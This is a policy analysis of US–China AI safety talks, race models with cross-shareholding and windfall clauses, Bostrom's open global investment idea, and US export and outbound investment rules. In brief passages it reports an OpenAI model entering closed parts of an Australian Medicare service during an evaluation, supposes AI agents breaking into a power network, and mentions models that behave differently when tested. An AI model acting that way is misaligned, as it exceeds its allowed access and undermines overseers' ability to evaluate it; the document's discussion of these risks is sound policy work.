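The Chinese side seems to want a fairly detailed arrangement. Before the November round, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations and set out three directions for the talks. The governments would agree on how to grade AI risks. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for not reporting. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. It would be notable if China accepted penalties for not reporting, given how its delegation treated the subject in Geneva.

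Even a prompt warning might not reassure anyone. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network, and a US official phones Beijing to say it was an accident. Somebody who had ordered a deliberate attack would make the same call, so it should not make Chinese officials think an accident any more likely than they did before.

Evidence could change their minds. Suppose the US official also sends records of what the agents did, and that Chinese checks would pass 90% of records of a real accident and 30% of forged ones. If the records pass, the probability that the incident was an accident rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The channel would therefore be more useful if the governments agreed beforehand on what records to hand over.

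Those records would belong to a company, and companies have not taken part in the official talks. Lim and Kok call private-sector involvement a key missing element. On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the UN Security Council with their own proposals for sharing incident reports.

The channel could be slow because companies are not part of it. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare data service that were closed to the public. A company is likely to know about such an incident before any government does, so a fast channel between Washington and Beijing would also need rules on how quickly developers report to their own governments. In a related proposal, Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next consider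 what developers must do before they release a system.

### Whether talks need trust first

George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, considered the New York meeting a success because it kept the dialogue going, but said substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". After the Shenzhen summit, Chen suggested starting with something easier than AI, such as farm trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Small successes can build trust, but trust from one field may not carry over to another. Americans can check farm trade by counting the soybeans that China buys, but they have no similar way to count AI incidents that a Chinese developer doesn't disclose.

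Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Korea Times that trust is unrealistic and that the talks should aim for "mutual visibility". Each side would learn enough about the other's fears, and how it is addressing them, that neither could use suspicion as an excuse for reckless speed. Thorbecke cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expects that leaders who can't see the other side's safety work will assume there isn't any. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for the notification system, saying it requires only that both countries admit to shared vulnerabilities.

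The trouble with this argument is that visibility also has uses other than safety. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, supports the dialogue partly because it would help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remark may help win support for the talks in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to reveal less, because sharing information about a weakness takes some confidence that the other side won't use it.

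The amount of trust the talks need therefore depends on what the two sides share. At a Brookings Institution event in October, described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the researcher Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents and drawing on what is already public. Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build enclosures that can contain them. A country that shares such methods gives away little that a rival could use against it. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought an arms-control treaty was the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

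Sun is probably right that incident notification can start without much trust. Chen's view fits distillation and AI weapons better, because progress there would require each side to reveal things it has strong reasons to hide. Publishing safety results requires less trust than any of these, and developers could do much more of it. Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations alongside any release over the previous year.

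Thorbecke also wanted the talks kept separate from the economic contest, so that nobody could trade safety promises for concessions on tariffs or chips. Instead, Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and officials prepared the November round within the trade framework. This has some advantages. The two already meet regularly and have their presidents' backing, and Chan thinks approval from the top matters a great deal on the Chinese side. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.

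## Whether a stake in a rival makes an AI race safer

Either government could end the AI dialogue at short notice, but a cross-shareholding would still give each developer a reason to want the other to succeed. A stake could therefore partly substitute for amity between companies that have none. How much it could do so depends largely on whether the people who decide how fast to develop AI are motivated by money.

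### How enmity leads to corner-cutting

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

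A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The word "enmity" is slightly misleading, because a team can have e = 1 without hating anyone. For example, a company has e = 1 if it cares only about its own profit and would earn nothing if its rival won.

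Suppose an American developer has a capability of 1 and a Chinese developer 0.5, and both know this. If the American developer takes full precautions, its score is 0. The Chinese developer can beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, which gives it almost a 50% chance of winning safely. With an enmity of 1, it would get nothing from an American success, so it will try. To stay ahead, the American developer has to cut its own safety level to 0.5, at which point its rival could catch up only by dropping all precautions. The American developer still wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster.

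If the Chinese developer's enmity is 0.5, a fully safe American win is worth 0.5 to it, as much as it could get by racing. It therefore has no reason to race, and the American developer can take full precautions. Between these cases, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.75, the safety level is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67, and the chance of disaster is one in three. The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader takes fewer precautions when the follower's enmity is higher.

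Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. Its expected gain is that increase times the difference in value between winning and losing, which is the safety level times enmity, e. Its expected loss is the added risk of disaster, ε, times its chance of winning, which is 1/n with n equal teams. Gain and loss balance when the safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Within that limit, halving enmity doubles the safety level, and doubling the number of teams halves it.

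Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn use a more recent model and find that consolidation can help in some environments, but they don't recommend it for all.

The 2013 model assumes one race with one winner, but real developers release one AI model after another, and the second-best can earn a lot of money. If coming second already pays well, enmity between companies starts below 1, and a stake in a rival can do less to reduce it.

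### Pledging the winnings

Companies could also reduce enmity without owning each other's shares by adopting a windfall clause, an advance commitment to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the 2013 model. In this version, the winner and losers get the same value from the donated money, so the companies compete only for the profits the winner keeps.

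The clause's effect depends on the share of the windfall pledged, τ, and on how much the companies dislike donating money compared with keeping it, d. At d = 0, a donated dollar is worth as much to them as a dollar kept, and at d = 1 it is worth nothing to them. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If companies with an enmity of 1 pledge half their windfall and d is 0.4, their effective enmity is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. If they pledge all of it, they have nothing left to compete for and take full precautions.

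In the example that Bova and colleagues use most, with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, both companies gain by signing away their whole windfall as long as d is no more than about 0.4. They give up money but avoid a disaster that might have left them with nothing. Companies will accept causes they like less when the race is more dangerous. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company gives up money alone. After the companies learn who is ahead, the leader would like a weaker clause but usually still prefers the original to none.

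Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it and so break its pledge. A US–Chinese pair would also have to agree on who gives the money away. If an American foundation chose the causes, a Chinese developer might see the donations as nearly worthless, and the clause would do little to reduce its enmity.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories and provides some evidence that a smaller prize can slow a race a lot. Cutting the prize for commercial leadership from half of what the industry stands to gain at the end of the race to a quarter, with everything else unchanged, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The laboratories cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%. Gan takes the 75% from a published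 scenario and does not present it as a forecast. When Gan starts from 25% instead, competition for the prize explains a smaller part of the danger. The laboratories in the model race only for commercial reasons, so the model cannot show how a smaller prize would affect a government that fears falling behind.

### A worked cross-shareholding

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can include those other motives. In it, two developers each own a share s of the other, and neither can sell before the race ends. Money makes up a fraction w of the value of winning. The rest is security, prestige or power, which shareholders cannot divide, so all of it goes to the winner. Without the shares, the loser would get nothing, so enmity starts at 1.

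The winner gives up a share s of the money and keeps everything else, which leaves it with 1 − ws and gives the loser ws. Behaviour depends on the loser's payoff as a fraction of the winner's, because shrinking both payoffs by the same factor does not change the balance between racing and holding back. Effective enmity is therefore 1 − ws/(1 − ws), which simplifies to (1 − 2ws)/(1 − ws).

If each developer owns 20% of the other and only money matters, effective enmity is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If money is 30% of the prize, effective enmity rises to 0.88 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.94. The table also shows the chance of disaster in the earlier example, where the leader is ahead by 0.5 and the chance is 50% if neither developer owns shares in the other.

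| Share each owns | Effective enmity, only money matters | Chance of disaster | Effective enmity, money is 30% of the prize | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 44% | 0.97 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 33% | 0.94 | 47% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 13% | 0.90 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.82 | 39% |

Between two purely commercial companies, a 20% cross-shareholding would cut the danger by a third. Where security or prestige dominates, it would change little, and even a 50% cross-shareholding, which is close to a merger, would leave most of the danger in place. A windfall clause has the same limitation. If money is 30% of the prize and d is 0.4, pledging every dollar lowers effective enmity only to 0.80.

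The formula slightly overstates how much the shares reduce enmity, because it ignores that the winner also owns part of the loser and so gets some of its money back. Counting this raises effective enmity with 20% stakes from 0.75 to 0.80 when only money matters, and from 0.94 to 0.95 when money is 30% of the prize.

A bigger problem is that investors often get inside information along with their shares. In the 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know everyone's capabilities than when they know nobody's, because they can see when the race is close. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know nothing and averages 67% if they know everything. A 20% cross-shareholding would lower the 50% to 33% if the teams still knew nothing. If it also gave them full knowledge, the chance would be 56%, which is worse than the original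 50%. American and Chinese developers already learn a lot about each other from published tests, so a real stake would probably do less harm than this. But a stake meant to make a race safer should still come without a board seat, since that could give the investor inside information.

The shares would also affect only the two companies that hold them. When one of the three laboratories in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level best for all three together, its rivals slow down only partly. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. An American developer with a Chinese partner would still face competition from other American developers.

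### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the 2013 model, has since proposed shareholding on a much larger scale. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) while people and governments around the world own their shares. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks today's industry already roughly works this way, and he presents the idea without great confidence, as an option worth comparing with others.

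The fullest version of Bostrom's proposal has a single company with several classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand, though he says the numbers are only examples. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders or other key parties could receive class C shares. Strategic rivals would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% of the company per country.

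The share classes separate profit from control. Suppose that 1% of the shares are class C and the rest are class A. A country that owned 20% of the company, all in class A, would receive 20% of the profits but have less than 2% of the votes. This might reassure Washington, but it would give Beijing little say over a technology it regards as vital.

Bostrom suggests several ways to make it hard for the host government to take over the company. The government could pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. The company could put data centres and copies of its models in several countries. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop working if enough of them withdrew their consent. Politicians and business people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

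The argument that all this would make a race between the United States and China safer needs four premises:

1. Rivals may buy the shares.
2. They believe that the host country will honour the shares.
3. Owning the shares weakens their urge to race.
4. The effort that this frees goes into safety.

### Whether rivals could buy the shares and rely on them

Both countries have laws that would stop most large purchases by the other today. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries with strained relations to the United States may need special waivers. He says that even in mid-2025 they could get a small indirect holding by buying shares in listed companies, such as SoftBank, that had invested in AI developers. Such small holdings are unlikely to affect a government's AI policy.

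Even if the law allowed a large stake, a Chinese investor would have to trust the United States to honour it after an American company won the race. Bostrom warns that an AGI company might make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work, which would make it a tempting political target. American law also allows the government to freeze or seize foreign-owned assets in a national security crisis.

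Bostrom's main reply is that shares are safer than the alternatives. A later version of the paper compares shares with international agreements. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement that promised full cooperation after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended that cooperation. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law. Property has stronger protection, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

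Bostrom also replies that foreigners still buy large amounts of US government bonds, which suggests that they expect the United States to keep its financial commitments, according to *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary times, but the bond market today offers little evidence about whether the shares would hold their value after one American company had just built the most powerful technology in history.

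Doubts about whether the shares will be honoured weaken their effect. Suppose a Chinese developer owns 20% of an American rival, which owns nothing in return, and only money matters. The Chinese developer's effective enmity is 0.80 if it is certain that the United States will honour the shares, and 0.90 if it thinks the chance is 50%. If that chance is 50% and money makes up only 30% of the value of winning, its effective enmity is 0.97. In the earlier example, an effective enmity of 0.97 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to about 48%.

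### A Chinese host company

Bostrom says that any technologically capable country could host an open AGI company, meaning one whose foreign investors can rely on their rights. One reader called this misleading because the proposal relies on secure property rights and independent companies, and China is weaker on both. The Chinese Communist Party can also intervene in the courts and in company decisions. Bostrom answered that these facts make an open Chinese company less likely to exist but not a worse idea, since it would be better than a Chinese AGI company whose foreign investors could not rely on their rights.

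The answer is a fair defence of the ideal, but it does little to help two developers considering a share swap now. They need to know how likely China is to honour the American side's holding. If American investors think this is less likely than Chinese investors think it is that the United States will honour theirs, the Americans will want a larger holding or a lower price, and the two sides may never agree on terms. Bostrom admits that he understands Chinese politics even less than AI politics in general.

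### Whether owners would race less

The proposal is weakest at reducing the urge to race, as Bostrom largely concedes. A host government might restrict exports of the best AI, which could leave a country that only owned shares rich but dependent. Rival states may therefore run their own projects even if they have invested heavily in the American company and trust the United States to respect their property. Bostrom says the offer of shares is "certainly not enough" to stop them, but might reduce the urgency or size of their efforts "at the margins".

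*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Officials willing to take that risk are unlikely to change course for a share of the rival's profits, which is a reason to expect a stake to have only a small effect on safety.

Communications satellites are a similar case. Intelsat, an international consortium based in Washington, gave member countries shares and votes roughly in proportion to what they invested. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries nevertheless set up a rival system, Intersputnik. Satellites mattered far less to national security than advanced AI probably will.

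Bostrom has two better replies. The first is that China would have even more reason to race if the United States ran AGI development as a secret government project or left it to companies with a few private owners, since China would then get neither profits nor votes. Even a small effect from a stake would be an improvement on those options. The second is that a stake might tip the balance if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. A country that had already concluded that it should slow down would find it easier to do so if it owned part of the project that continued.

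*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two profit-seeking companies, fits the second reply. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race, and two that start level cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Here too, the companies' willingness to hold back depends on how dangerous the race is, so a stake in a rival may not do much good until there is evidence of the danger.

The cross-shareholding calculation may also be too pessimistic about money, because it treats 20% of a fortune as worth a quarter of 80%. Bostrom notes that AGI might create so much wealth that even a tiny share would satisfy almost any desire a person or country could have. A Chinese shareholder with a fifth of the profits might then be about as content as an owner with all of them. But money is only part of the prize. If it is 30% of what winning is worth and a fifth is as good as the whole, effective enmity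 falls to 0.70 and the chance of disaster in the example falls from 47% to 29%. Many people also care about having more than others do, as Bostrom acknowledges, and a fifth would not satisfy them.

Who owns the shares also matters. A Chinese pension fund might hold most of China's 20%, while the engineers and officials who set the pace of development hold none. Bostrom hopes members of the political and economic elite would invest personally. Personal stakes could influence them, but a Chinese official with a private fortune in an American AI company would be in a delicate position at home.

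### Where the freed effort would go

A developer that feels less pressure to race could use the time for safety tests, but it could also use it to sell products, or pay higher dividends. Investment might also speed up AI development, since a company that issues new shares gets cash to spend on computing power. When the paper appeared on the online forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that countries should buy only existing shares on the stock market, which would give the company no new money. Another wanted regulators to make sure that most of the investment went into safety research.

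Bostrom relies mainly on regulation for safety. The host government could require safety tests, block a dangerous product or stop development. The company could also refuse to build something it considered too risky, so a dangerous project would need the approval of both. A company with a large lead could pause to give its safety researchers time. These are good reasons to prefer a regulated company to an unregulated one, but they don't depend on foreign ownership.

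Gan's model suggests that a slower race might help even if none of the freed computing power went to safety research. In the model, laboratories that cut back on capability research give that computing power to their customers and keep safety research at 5% of the total. The risk still falls, because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Adding safety research without slowing the race works less well. When Gan raises safety research to 25%, the laboratories increase capability research from 50% to 75% in response, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

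Algon cites Wei Dai's objection that the scheme would unfairly reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies for having increased the risk to everyone. Bostrom replies that society does not generally tax people for such risks, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the existing rules. Higher taxes on huge gains would be compatible with the proposal, so long as they stayed well below 100%. Still, a stake is meant to change behaviour through financial rewards, so it is awkward if the largest rewards go to those who raced hardest.

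### What players do when they fall behind

In the 2013 model, the follower's willingness to take risks forces the leader to take them too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) gives some evidence on whether people behave this way. Online volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

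The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than a player could earn in a single round. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the task to a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Neither prediction the researchers registered in advance came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of how much players liked risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to copy each other. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just made one.

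The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern seems to disappear or reverse. The researchers also found the effect only after their original predictions had failed, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

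In the game, unlike in an AI race, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players also had no share in each other's prizes, so the experiment did not test whether a stake would have made them more careful. A new version could test this cheaply by giving the loser 20 of the winner's 100 points.

For a US–Chinese partnership, the players' tendency to copy each other may matter more than the effect of falling behind. If developers behave like these players, a visibly careful leader could make its weaker partner more careful too, without either owning a stake in the other. If falling behind does make people reckless, a stake would help most if the weaker partner held it, and that is currently the Chinese one.

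A fair swap of shares would do the opposite. Suppose the American developer is worth four times as much as the Chinese one, and they exchange shares of equal value. If the American developer gets 20% of the Chinese one, the Chinese developer gets 5% of the American one. Even if only money matters, the Chinese developer's effective enmity is then 1 − 0.05/0.80, or about 0.94, while the American developer's is about 0.79. To get 20% of the American developer without paying cash, the Chinese developer would have to give up 80% of its own shares, which would make it a subsidiary.

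## What US law lets developers share and own

US export controls limit what an American developer may give a Chinese partner, and US investment rules limit how much each may own of the other. In a hypothetical case, an American and a Chinese developer set up a joint venture in Singapore to study deception in AI models. Each owns half and contributes 20 engineers. The American developer also contributes an unreleased model, and the Chinese developer contributes money. The venture plans to train a few small models and publish most of its findings. It would also have to satisfy Chinese regulators and antitrust law, but the American trade and investment rules affect nearly every term of the deal.

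### Chips, models and know-how

The Commerce Department runs most US export controls. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it is sending, where, to whom and for what use. "Sending" includes emailing a file abroad and "deemed exports", such as showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California. A Chinese engineer with a US green card is not a foreign national for this purpose, so the venture's American parent would need to know the immigration status of everyone who sees the technology.

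The venture would have trouble getting chips. Since October 2022 suppliers have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and the US government has repeatedly changed which ones it will license. For example, it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and let them resume a few months later. Basing the venture in Singapore would not necessarily help. Since October 2023 suppliers have also needed a licence to sell such chips to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and that rule might cover a venture with two equal parents.

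The partners could instead leave the chips in an American data centre and let the Chinese engineers use them remotely. For years this was a large gap in the export controls, because renting time on a chip does not move it. The Commerce Department narrowed the gap with its November 2026 restrictions.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps). In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which left no general control on weights. Most knowledge about how to train a language model is not on Commerce's control list either, so an American engineer can usually explain a training method to a Chinese colleague without a licence. Commerce does control knowledge of how to design and make advanced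 chips, so the venture's engineers would have to avoid discussing that subject.

All this applies only if the partner is not on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Foreign organisations on the list generally cannot receive anything under Commerce's jurisdiction, even ordinary unpublished software, without a licence, which Commerce often refuses. Commerce added Huawei in 2019 and Z.ai in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted an international meeting on AI safety in 2024. In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on the list, then suspended the extension that November under the trade truce with China. Whenever the extension is in force, a fifty-fifty venture with Z.ai faces the same restrictions as Z.ai.

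Published research is exempt from these rules. Anyone may send a public paper to anyone, including an organisation on the Entity List, and the same is generally true of software that anyone can download. A related exemption covers unpublished results of basic research that the researchers are free to publish. This exemption still applies if a partner checks a draft for its own secrets, but not if the researchers accept limits on publishing their findings. It also does not cover controlled technology that somebody brings into the project. The Singapore venture could therefore discuss its findings on deception freely, as long as it intended to publish them, but any controls on the American developer's unreleased model would still apply.

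### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Commerce can also require a licence for an item that its published rules do not restrict, by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented because it extended export controls both to AI models and to the provision of access to them.

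Anthropic presumably switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check their users' nationality.

Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fits the legal basis identified a few days later in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with military-intelligence users. Just Security points out that Commerce has used "is informed" letters fairly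 regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This restriction was new in its breadth and went far beyond the stated worry, since even a nurse in Canada lost access.

The order was also made quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. A developer planning a foreign partnership therefore cannot rely on a sympathetic agency to warn it in time.

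Commerce withdrew the order in two steps. In late June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that this followed a national security review with the company. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

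The interruption lasted 19 days. A joint research project could survive that, but on 12 June nobody knew how long the interruption would last. The partners in Singapore would need a contract that let the American developer withdraw its model immediately without paying damages. The Chinese developer would then be committing money and staff to a project that could suddenly lose the main thing it was studying, and it would reasonably ask for something in return.

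The June order also blocked hosted access, which developers often suggest as the safer way to let outsiders study a model without sharing its weights. The approved list from late June could in principle serve as a template for research partnerships, with Commerce naming who may use a system and for what. But a Chinese developer would be unlikely to get on such a list while the government's main fear is diversion to Chinese military intelligence.

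### The present rule on American investment

A separate rule, the outbound investment rule in Part 850 of title 31 of the federal regulations, limits what the American developer may own. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and applies to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US companies and anyone in the United States. They may not make certain investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing firms, and must tell the Treasury about others. These investments include purchases of shares, loans that carry a share of profits or a board seat, new operations in China, and some stakes in foreign investment funds. They also include joint ventures with a Chinese person or firm, "wherever located", so the Singapore address makes no difference here either.

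For AI, the consequence depends on how much computing power went into training and what the system is for.

| What the Chinese firm or joint venture develops | Present rule | Treasury's October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed solely or intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences | Banned | Banned |
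| AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice required | Banned |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notice required | Banned |
| Other AI | No restriction | Banned |

A firm that does anything on the notice list moves to the banned list if it is also on certain government lists, including the Entity List.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is well under the 10²⁵ limit, even though V3 was one of the best Chinese models of its day. If V3 had been DeepSeek's largest model, an American could have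 bought shares in the company and only had to notify the Treasury, unless another part of the rule applied.

Whether Part 850 applies to a joint venture depends on what the venture itself develops, regardless of the Chinese parent's other work. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the lower threshold. If the imagined Singapore venture trained only models of that size and avoided the listed uses, its owners would not even have to notify the Treasury.

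A joint venture would need to be careful with the American developer's large model. Under Part 850, "developing" an AI system includes substantively modifying someone else's, so retraining the model to make it more honest might count as developing a system far above the limit. Customising or fine-tuning a third party's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use does not count, which would cover a good deal of alignment research. But this exception does not apply if the work is for penetration testing, and researchers often test how dangerous a model is by asking it to carry out simulated attacks on computer systems.

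When a deal requires notice, the investor has until 30 days after closing to file and does not need the Treasury's permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the programme has no case-by-case review. Investors decide for themselves which category a deal falls into, after what the rule calls a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and face a penalty if they get it wrong.

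Investors have filed few notices under the outbound investment rule. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 in the first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year. When the department estimated the rule's costs in 2024, it used 318 a year as an upper bound. Investors may have stayed away from Chinese AI altogether, or some may have failed to file. The Treasury has found at least one failure to file. In October 2026 it fined Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 because a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had not reported an investment of about $92,000 in a Shanghai robotics firm. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) says that the Treasury discovered the deal through its own monitoring.

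Part 850 has two exceptions that a safety project might use. The Treasury can exempt a deal that it finds to be in the national interest. The rule also doesn't cover transactions by government employees, grantees or contractors on official US government business. If a federal agency hired the American developer to run the joint project, the rule might not apply, though the agency would have to want a Chinese partner.

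### Treasury's proposal to ban AI deals

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Treasury released proposed regulations to carry it out on 22 October 2026 and published them in the Federal Register four days later (91 FR 67396). The proposed regulations refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order of 29 September told agencies to use that term. They apply to nearly all AI, not only to systems far beyond human ability.

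Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains what counts as an SI system and as developing one. An SI system can be a model, any application or tool that runs on one, an agent, an AI-enabled robot or a self-driving vehicle. A company develops an SI system if it builds one or "enhances or extends the capability" of somebody else's. Developing also includes working through an affiliate and giving "high-level oversight" or "conceptual input", so a holding company that steers a subsidiary's AI work could count as a developer. The only express exception is for using an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes. Americans could not make a covered investment in a Chinese firm that develops any SI system.

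The proposal also defines Chinese firms more broadly. A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that the proposal adds members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and companies that the Chinese government or certain other covered persons direct or control, regardless of how much of the company they own. A company headquartered in the United States could also be covered if its main business activities were in China.

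Under this proposal the Singapore venture would become illegal as soon as it planned to train its first small model. Even training no models might not keep it legal, because alignment researchers increasingly use AI models to test other models, and a testing tool that runs on a model is itself an SI system under the definition. The venture might be legal if it only wrote test questions for people to mark, or if it only experimented with other companies' models for internal purposes, though in the second case it would have trouble licensing its results.

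Holland & Knight says the proposal covers joint ventures whether or not the partners form a new company. It exempts contracts that are secondary to a deal, but not those that transfer technology or technical knowledge, and the Treasury has asked for comments on where to draw the line. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes the Treasury's view that ordinary licensing, consulting and procurement contracts generally fall outside the programme, while co-development depends on the structure of the deal. That passage is about pharmaceuticals, but the same reasoning should help a plain contract between AI developers. Two companies are probably not in a joint venture if they each pay their own staff, share no profits and publish their results, but they might be if they split costs, pool technology and own the results together.

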